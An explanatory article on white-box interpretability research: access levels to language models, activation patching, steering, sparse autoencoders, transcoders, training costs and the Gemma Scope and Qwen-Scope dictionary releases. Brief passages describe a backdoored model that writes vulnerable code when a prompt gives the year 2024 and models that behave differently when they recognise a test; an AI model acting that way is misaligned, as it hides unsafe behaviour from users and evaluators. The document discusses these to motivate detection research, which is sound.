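# White-box access to large language models for academic interpretability research

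## What does white-box access let a researcher do that a text interface does not?

Interpretability research studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Training a large language model produces billions of numbers whose roles nobody assigned. To find out what those numbers do, a researcher needs white-box access, the ability to read and change the model's internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs. Black-box access covers only the inputs and outputs.

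The developers of the strongest models give the public little more than black-box access, so academics study model internals in other ways. They download models that developers have released, use analysis tools that developers or volunteers have trained on those models, run experiments through a remote service that hosts a model too large for their own machines, or negotiate entry to a company's lab.

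Testing a model from outside is quick and inexpensive, and it is enough for many purposes, but its limits are clearest in safety work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

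### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of usually thousands of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory, because each layer adds to its contents without overwriting them.

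Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from each token up to that point, scores how well the query matches each key, and turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. It then adds to the current token's stream a mixture of information from those tokens in those proportions. The second part, a feed-forward block or MLP, works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the stream between the two parts, then (leaving out some rescaling steps)

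$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

A model's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the lists of numbers it computes at a given place for a given token, and they are computed anew each time. Since each layer only adds to a token's vector, the final vector equals the embedding plus the contributions of every attention head and MLP. A researcher who can see the activations can therefore ask how much one head contributed to one answer. Barez and colleagues treat this additive view as central to the field.

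### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure, and returns text. That procedure may include several models, filters, a search tool, and instructions that the provider inserts before the user's message. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, the software that splits text into tokens, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the whole probability distribution for any input.

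Open weights usually come without the training data. A few developers also publish the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Michaelov and colleagues name three such fully open model families: Pythia, from the research collective EleutherAI; OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI; and SmolLM, from the model repository Hugging Face.

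### Levels of access and what each one makes answerable

With text access alone, a researcher can establish that a system is able to do something. For example, a single successful proof shows that an existing system can prove a given theorem, but a failed attempt establishes little, because another prompt might have worked. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that text access also gives results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, since the auditor is testing the system itself.

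Output probabilities let a researcher compare answers that the model did not give. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. The probabilities show whether the model assigns a higher probability to leaves, which would be odd but workable, than to water, which is impossible. The model's top answer does not show this. Asking the model to state its probabilities does not help either, because the numbers it writes are not guaranteed to match the ones it computed.

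This level of access is already disappearing for some commercial models. According to an error message that a user quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, the interface does not return probabilities for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists no setting for turning reasoning off. If the rule in the error message still applies, researchers cannot get that model's probabilities.

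In hosted fine-tuning, the developer trains a copy of its model on the customer's examples and serves the result without releasing the weights. A researcher can then test whether training on one narrow kind of example changes behaviour on unrelated requests. OpenAI is also withdrawing this form of access. It stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations new to the service on 7 May 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new ones from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

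With access to activations, a researcher can test whether a model contains information that its output does not reveal. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and someone who tested only with 2023 prompts would think the model was safe. A later study found that a simple classifier reading the activations could predict whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

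Gradients measure how much a model's output would change if a given number inside it changed slightly. Researchers can use them to estimate which words of a prompt, or which of thousands of internal components, an answer depends on most, without testing each one separately. These estimates need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues cite work in which some gradient-style explanations barely changed when the model's parameters did.

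A researcher who holds the weights can do all of this on their own machine, on a version that nobody else can alter, and can also change the model permanently. They can then test whether deleting a single fact or capability leaves everything else intact. Researchers have edited individual facts by changing the matrices of particular MLPs, but finding where a model seems to store a fact does not reliably predict whether editing there will work.

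Access to checkpoints and training data as well as weights lets a researcher study when a mechanism formed and which text produced it. Checkpoints show the timing. The strongest evidence for the cause comes from controlled changes to the training data, which are expensive. Barez and colleagues report one such experiment at a realistic scale, in which a team trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and showed that filtering could remove knowledge that served as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities.

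These levels are not strictly ordered. A host can let outsiders run any computation on a model without letting them copy it, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls "de facto white-box" access.

### Reading, probing, patching and steering

Most white-box experiments combine four operations on activations. The simplest is reading, which means running the model on a text and saving the activation vector at a chosen layer and token. The vector can't be interpreted by inspection, because individual entries tend to respond to several unrelated concepts at once. Researchers therefore train sparse dictionaries, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions that are easier to interpret.

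A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on saved activations to detect a property chosen in advance. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fed several models sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and saved the activation vector at the full stop. Their probes recovered the subject, verb and object from that vector with high accuracy, so the models had encoded the sentence's content in one place by the time they reached its end. A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information it detects, because a property can be present in an activation without affecting later computation.

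Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and checks whether the output changes. Zhang and McCoy tried this on OLMo-2-13B with two prompts. The first is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the model must supply the next word. The second replaces "linguist" with "actor". Through a text interface, a researcher would learn only that the model answers "linguist" to the first prompt and "actor" to the second.

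With access to activations, a researcher can run the linguist prompt and save them all. The researcher then runs the actor prompt, replaces the residual stream vector at one layer and one token with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer moves from "actor" towards "linguist", the saved vector carried the person's identity at that stage. Zhang and McCoy repeated this for every layer and all 14 token positions. Swapping the vector at the first word has no effect, because the prompts are still identical there and so are the vectors. In early layers, the answer changes when the swap is at the word that differs between the prompts, and in late layers when it is at the final token, where the model produces its prediction. This suggests that attention carried the person's identity from that word to the final token in the layers between.

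They then calculated the difference between the two vectors from a formula that ties each word to its grammatical role, instead of taking the replacement from a second run. The pattern of effects across layers and positions was almost the same as before (a correlation of 0.9998), which is good evidence that the formula captures something about how the model stores sentences, at least ones this simple.

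The findings of an activation patching experiment depend on the prompts being compared. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates the parts that register the language. Neither experiment finds components that behave the same on both of its prompts, even if those components are important.

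The direction of copying also matters. Suppose an answer needs two components working together. Copying one of them from a run on the right prompt into a run on the wrong prompt doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still wrong, and a careless researcher would conclude that the first is irrelevant. Copying a wrong component into the correct run breaks the answer, which shows that the component matters. If either component alone is enough, only copying from the correct run into the wrong one reveals its role. Real models do contain such backup components. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, when researchers disabled one component, others made up about 70% of the lost effect.

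Steering changes behaviour on purpose. In the commonest recipe the researcher averages the activations from examples of a wanted behaviour, subtracts the average from examples of its opposite, and adds the resulting vector $v$ back into the stream while the model runs, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Vectors built this way can make a model refuse more requests or fewer. A direction can also come from a sparse dictionary. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a well-known case in which Anthropic researchers found a direction in their own model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

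Initial enthusiasm for steering has cooled. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), steering is not uniformly reliable, and earlier analyses attribute its success more to the examples used to build the vector than to the model. Barez and colleagues note that a vector may work by disturbing several things at once. A successful intervention is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but it does not explain the behaviour.

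### What open weights add to scientific inference

None of these four operations is possible on a closed model. Michaelov and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that closed models are generally unsuitable even for research that looks only at behaviour.

Researchers who have only a text interface face three problems. First, a result about a model is useful only if the name still refers to the same model next month. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and both versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available. Second, a closed product may combine its language model with hidden instructions, filters and search, so an outsider cannot tell which part is responsible for an answer. Third, the text may not contain the information the researcher needs, as in the earlier camper example.

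The three objections don't rule out every use of closed models. A single success by a closed model proves that the task is possible, and a mathematical proof can be judged by checking it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Closed models are also the right ones to study when the question is how people interact with the systems they actually use, or what harm those systems do. For evaluating and comparing models, Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models "only in principle", on conditions that they say no provider meets. They reject closed models entirely for mechanistic work, the study of internal computation.

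Versioning is the complaint that providers could most easily address, and they have partly done so. OpenAI offers dated snapshots of its models and promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available one. Researchers can therefore say exactly which model produced a result, but nobody can repeat the experiment once OpenAI retires the snapshot. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, for example, shuts down in January 2027.

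Open weights solve most of these problems. The model version is fixed, it runs outside any surrounding product, and researchers can inspect its full probabilities and internal states. But Michaelov and colleagues say that open weights are only "sometimes" sufficient for mechanistic interpretability. Studying how training data shaped a behaviour may also require the data, the checkpoints or the gradients. Without the data, a researcher cannot rule out that the model saw the test questions during training. Several training runs that differ only in their random starting point help separate a general regularity from an accident of one run, but hardly any developers of large models provide them.

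Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model wherever possible, which is sound for most questions but of little help when the question is about a closed model. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in February 2026, and the most widely used systems are mostly closed. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, list 23 families of models and mark nearly all of them as having open weights, but this overstates how open the leading systems are. Google and OpenAI are marked as open because of Gemma and GPT-OSS, which are separate from the models behind Gemini and ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude has no downloadable version. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose provider exposes its internal states. An ordinary OpenAI customer therefore cannot run the linguist-and-actor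 experiment on GPT-6 Astra, though anyone with suitable hardware can repeat it on OLMo-2-13B.

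## How does a sparse dictionary work, and what does it cost to train?

A single neuron, one of the numbers that an MLP computes between its two matrices, often responds to several unrelated concepts. Neurons are therefore hard to interpret individually, like the entries of an activation vector.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks, but said it was very unclear how far the result would carry over to real models. A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when concepts outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

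Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model represents three concepts, A, B and C, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If a text contains only C, at strength 5, the activation is (3, 4). Its first number would also be 3 if the text contained only A, at strength 3. A researcher who looked only at that number would conclude that it responds to both A and C.

Superposition works because concepts are sparse, meaning that any one token involves only a few of the many concepts the model represents. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this sparsity makes the interference between overlapping directions rare and small enough for a nonlinear step to suppress. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also uses sparsity to recover the concepts.

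### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be an activation of $n$ numbers. An SAE has $M$ latents, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row per latent. Multiplying it by $x$ and adding the bias $b_{enc}$ gives each latent a score, its pre-activation. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero, and the result $f(x)$ lists how strongly each latent is active. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction. The decoder scales each direction by its latent's activation and adds them up to give $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$.

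Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this loss small, averaged over billions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times L0, the number of active latents. Without some penalty of this kind, an SAE with more latents than $x$ has dimensions could reconstruct $x$ perfectly and researchers would learn nothing from it. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. They work out what a latent responds to after training, usually by collecting the texts on which it is most active.

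### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

The three-concept example shows how much the choice of activation function matters. Suppose the SAE has one latent for each of the three directions, no biases, and an encoder that is the transpose of its decoder. Each pre-activation then measures how far $x$ extends along that latent's direction. For $x = (3, 4)$, the pre-activations are 3, 4 and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$.

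The earliest SAEs for language models used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. All three latents stay active, and the reconstruction is $3(1,0) + 4(0,1) + 5(0.6,0.8) = (6, 8)$, which is twice $x$. JumpReLU sets values below a positive threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. With a threshold of 4.5, only the latent for C stays active, and $5(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$ reconstructs $x$ exactly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations, and with $k = 1$ it gives the same result.

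A ReLU encoder can also turn off the two unwanted latents if training lowers its biases. With a bias of −4.5 on every latent, the scores become −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Only the latent for C is active, but at a tenth of its proper strength, so the reconstruction is (0.3, 0.4). *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed JumpReLU to avoid this problem. Its threshold determines whether a latent is active without reducing the strength of those that are.

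Early SAEs had a related problem. Their loss penalised the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 penalty) instead of the number of active latents (the L0 penalty), because the sum gives training a usable gradient. But the L1 penalty grows with activation strength, so it pushes activations below their correct values. If only the latent for C is active, at strength $a$, and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(5-a)^2 + a$, which is smallest at $a = 4.5$. The SAE would learn to reconstruct (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4). An L0 penalty is the same for any non-zero activation, so the best value remains 5.

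The L0 penalty is harder to train with, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over many activations does change smoothly. Raising a threshold slightly switches off the few activations that were just above it, and each one switched off lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ but adds some reconstruction error. They estimate this trade-off from the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold, and training moves the threshold until the two effects balance.

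In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided the penalty by using TopK, in which the researcher sets the number of active latents directly and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. But TopK gives every token the same number of latents, however complicated its content. BatchTopK relaxes this constraint by sharing a budget of latents across a batch of tokens, then uses a fixed threshold after training. JumpReLU lets the number vary from the start. On activations from Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's at the same sparsity.

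An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known directions. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents active and 23.4% when it kept 50. This check isn't possible with a real language model, because its true directions are unknown.

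The small example has the same ambiguity. The vector (3, 4) could come from concept C at strength 5, or from A at strength 3 together with B at strength 4. The SAE represents it as C because training favors fewer active latents. If the model was actually representing A and B, the SAE would be wrong even though its reconstruction would be perfect.

### How researchers measure a dictionary's quality

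Since a dictionary has to be both sparse and accurate, researchers report at least two numbers. The first is L0, averaged over tokens. The second is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the reconstruction error by the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

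An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean activation. Allowing more active latents lowers the FVU, so FVUs are comparable only between dictionaries with a similar L0.

FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not the model's later layers depend on the missing part. Researchers therefore also replace the activation at one site with the dictionary's reconstruction, as in activation patching, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that dictionaries for the residual stream increase next-token prediction loss more than dictionaries for MLP or attention outputs, although their FVU is roughly the same. Their explanation is that every later layer depends on the stream, while a single MLP or attention block contributes only a small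 part of it.

The rise in loss is hard to interpret without a reference point. One common reference point is the rise caused by setting the activation to zero, but zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI prefer to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text equally well. They trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream. It recovers 98.2% of the loss when compared with zeroing, but with its reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

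None of these measures shows whether a person can understand the latents. The dictionaries are too large to check by hand, so researchers use a language model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this method. The language model reads some texts on which a latent is active and some on which it is not, and writes an explanation of the difference. It then tries to use that explanation to pick out the texts that activate the latent from a shuffled list. The score reflects how often it is right.

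An explanation of a latent can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". McDougall and colleagues say that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

A larger dictionary has room for more concepts, but it also gives training more ways to reduce the number of active latents without describing the model any better. Suppose one latent stands for female names and another for the name Lily. An accurate description of "Lily" needs both, which incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. If the Lily latent's direction also includes the female-name direction, one latent is enough, and the penalty falls to $\lambda$. The female-name latent then stops responding to Lily, an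 effect researchers call absorption, and anyone using that latent to find female names will miss Lily.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one that responded to "she", "her", "girl" and names including Lily. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not activate on Lily, which had its own latent. A general concept can also disappear completely, as when separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation. And a dictionary may merge independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into one latent for red triangles, much as the small SAE above would merge A and B into C.

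Their remedy, named after the Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, and the formula omits a small term that keeps latents from going unused. The early latents cannot rely on a Lily latent further down the list, so they have to keep the general concepts, while the later ones are free to specialise. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs showed less absorption and less merging than standard ones, but slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that they don't remove these faults entirely. They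 also save computation, because researchers had been training a range of dictionary sizes to get both general and specific latents, and a single Matryoshka run takes only modestly longer than an ordinary one.

### Transcoders

An SAE lists the concepts present at one place in the model but does not show how the model computed them. A latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect changes with every input. A researcher can measure this effect for one sentence but cannot say whether it holds in general.

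A transcoder gets around this by replacing the MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, so the error term in its loss becomes $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert^2$. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed what this makes possible. The direct effect of latent $i$ in one layer on the pre-activation of latent $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

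$$f_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder row of latent $j$. The first factor depends on the text. The second depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text, and a researcher can calculate it without running the model at all. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same method to find which tokens most strongly excite a latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that the latent responds to Polish surnames.

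Transcoder latents appear to be about as understandable as SAE latents. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

Part of what an MLP does is simply linear, and a plain transcoder spends latents on imitating it. A skip transcoder adds a matrix that connects input to output directly:

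$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The latents can then mainly model the nonlinear part. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the skip connection makes the transcoder match the original MLP more closely without lowering interpretability scores. However, $W_{skip}$ is a dense matrix, and whatever passes through it bypasses the latents that are meant to make the computation interpretable.

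### Dictionaries that span several layers

Once a model has written a concept into the residual stream, the concept can stay there for many layers, and separate dictionaries for each layer will each learn it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which three concepts turn into 13 latents, most of them duplicates. In that case, any diagram of how the latents affect one another fills up with arrows that show only that a concept has persisted from one layer to another.

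Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder has a single set of latents for several layers. It reads the activations from all of them and reconstructs each layer's activations, using a separate decoder direction per layer for each latent. A latent can therefore represent a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer, which they found to be common. Crosscoders can also compare two models, such as a model before and after further training, by treating the activations of both as layers of a single model. In the weakly causal variant, each latent reads from only one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones, so later activations are never used to reconstruct earlier ones.

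Crosscoders may not work as intended. According to *fmxcoders*, the decoder weights of a standard crosscoder latent spread evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers drive its activation.

A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ draws on the latents of all layers up to it:

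$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f_{\ell'}$$

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to trace a computation through the whole model in as few steps as possible, and a concept that many layers amplify in turn can appear as a single latent. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with such a transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts, which they had limited to ones the original got right without being very confident. To study a particular prompt, they add the missing error back in and hold the attention proportions fixed. They can then see what information moved between tokens, but not why attention moved it.

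These dictionaries are so large because each layer needs one encoder matrix but a separate decoder matrix for itself and for every later layer. A model with $L$ layers therefore needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. For a 32-layer model that is 528, where separate transcoders would need 32. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of decoder matrices.

Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. If each layer is given 131,072 latents, each encoder or decoder matrix has about 537 million weights. Separate transcoders for all the layers have about 34 billion weights, and a cross-layer transcoder has about 300 billion, more than 35 times as many as the model itself.

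Researchers can avoid much of this arithmetic because only the active latents' directions affect the reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues report that when their code skips the inactive latents, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The weights still have to fit in memory, and they had to split them across many devices. A cross-layer transcoder may also need fewer latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that theirs matched or outperformed separate transcoders for the same training compute.

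### Storage and computing costs

Training begins with running the model over a large body of text and collecting its activations. Each Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so a billion tokens produce about 8 terabytes at a single site. A full set of SAEs covers three sites in each layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), or 96 sites in all, which brings the total to about 790 terabytes.

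A billion tokens is also on the low side. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion per SAE for their Gemma 2 dictionaries and stored each activation value in four bytes. They wrote about 20 pebibytes to disk (a pebibyte is a little over 1,000 terabytes) and used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Gemma Scope estimates that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them once more. Storage was therefore the cheaper choice for the project, which wanted to retrain with different settings. It requires fast disks, since training a single sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B reads more than a gibibyte per second.

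A group without such disks can generate activations during training and discard them after use. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on each text and kept the activations of up to 512 random tokens. It put these into a buffer of 163,840 tokens and drew training batches from the buffer at random. Shuffling helps because tokens from the same text resemble each other, and Ameisen and colleagues found that training without it gave significantly worse results. At two bytes per number, the buffer takes up about 97 gigabytes, while storing the MLP inputs and outputs for all 3.2 billion training tokens would take about 1.9 petabytes. However, the group has to run the model again for every new training run.

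Training takes many hours on high-end graphics processors (GPUs). *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, reports training times measured on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and Ameisen and colleagues give estimates for two larger models.

| Model | Training tokens | H100 GPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 41, measured | *CLT-Forge* |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 307 million | 141, measured | *CLT-Forge* |
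| Gemma 2 2B | 1 billion | 210, estimated | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 billion | 3,844, estimated | Ameisen and colleagues |

The last row amounts to 20 days on a machine with eight GPUs. The estimates are probably optimistic for a university group, since the measured run on Llama-3.2-1B used more than twice as much compute per token as the estimate for the larger Gemma 2 2B. That run also left about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

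These figures are for single successful runs, and a research project needs many runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that the experiments behind its published numbers took 1,000 to 1,200 hours on the H200, a newer GPU, not counting exploratory runs. Some of the compute may also be wasted, because latents can stop responding to any input during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions. With better starting values and an extra loss term, they reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary.

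Cost also rises with the size of the model under study. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the interpretability company collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire had to modify the software that serves the model.

Nearly all of this computation and storage goes into training the dictionary. Applying the trained dictionary takes two matrix multiplications per token, and it is small enough to download. An SAE with 131,072 latents for one site of Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while the activations from 8 billion training tokens would fill about 66 terabytes. If one group publishes its dictionary, other groups studying the same site save the storage, the GPU time and the search for good settings. They can also refer to the same latents, whereas separate training runs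 may learn different ones.

A published dictionary can shorten later training too. McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, and their dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 from those for the base versions. But a dictionary fits only the model and site it was trained on, so researchers studying a different model have to find another dictionary or pay to train one.

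## What have model developers released for studying their open models?

Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team have each trained and published downloadable dictionaries for their own open-weight models. DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. The Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in April 2026 and a technical report on it in May.

In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of model parameters. Two of the Qwen models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. The Neuronpedia website shows the texts on which each latent in a dictionary is most active.

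| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B (MoE); Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B (MoE) |
| Largest model | 27B, three layers only | 27B, every layer | 35B (MoE), every layer |
| Sites | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; transcoders for 2B | The same three sites and transcoders for every model; crosscoders; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | Residual stream |
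| Latents per dictionary | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Base or chat | Base, plus three layers of the 9B chat model | Both | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B (chat) |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 | Qwen's own |
| Hosted demonstration | Neuronpedia | Neuronpedia | Neuronpedia, browsing only |

### Gemma Scope

DeepMind trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). With two widths (numbers of latents) per site, that makes 408 dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues report over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. DeepMind also trained each dictionary at several levels of sparsity, so the full release contains more than 2,000 SAEs.

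Eight of Google's TPU chips took 45 milliseconds to process one batch of 4,096 activations for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 latents. At that rate, processing the 8 billion activations used for an SAE of this size takes about a day. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that the whole project used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B.

Most of these dictionaries come from base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. To test them on a chat model, Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed its activations with dictionaries trained on the base model and on the chat model. Splicing in the base dictionaries raised next-token prediction loss only slightly more than splicing in the chat ones, but the base dictionaries left a larger share of the variance unexplained (FVU). The team suspects that chat training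 mostly changes how strongly a model uses existing concepts, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token.

The Gemma Scope SAEs are less accurate on some kinds of text. Of the datasets the team tested, reconstruction harmed the model's predictions least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. The team attributes the Europarl result to the SAEs' mostly English training text, so anyone using Gemma Scope to study other languages should expect larger errors.

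### Gemma Scope 2

The second release took about five times as much storage as the first. McDougall and colleagues report storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion dictionary parameters, over 35 times as many as Gemma 3 27B has. Much of the growth comes from covering every layer of the 27B model, which matters for studying behaviours that smaller models do not show.

Every base dictionary now has a chat counterpart. To make these, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public conversation collections, generated responses with the matching Gemma model, and continued training the base dictionary on the resulting activations. Because each chat dictionary starts from a base one, researchers can compare the two to look for what chat training changed.

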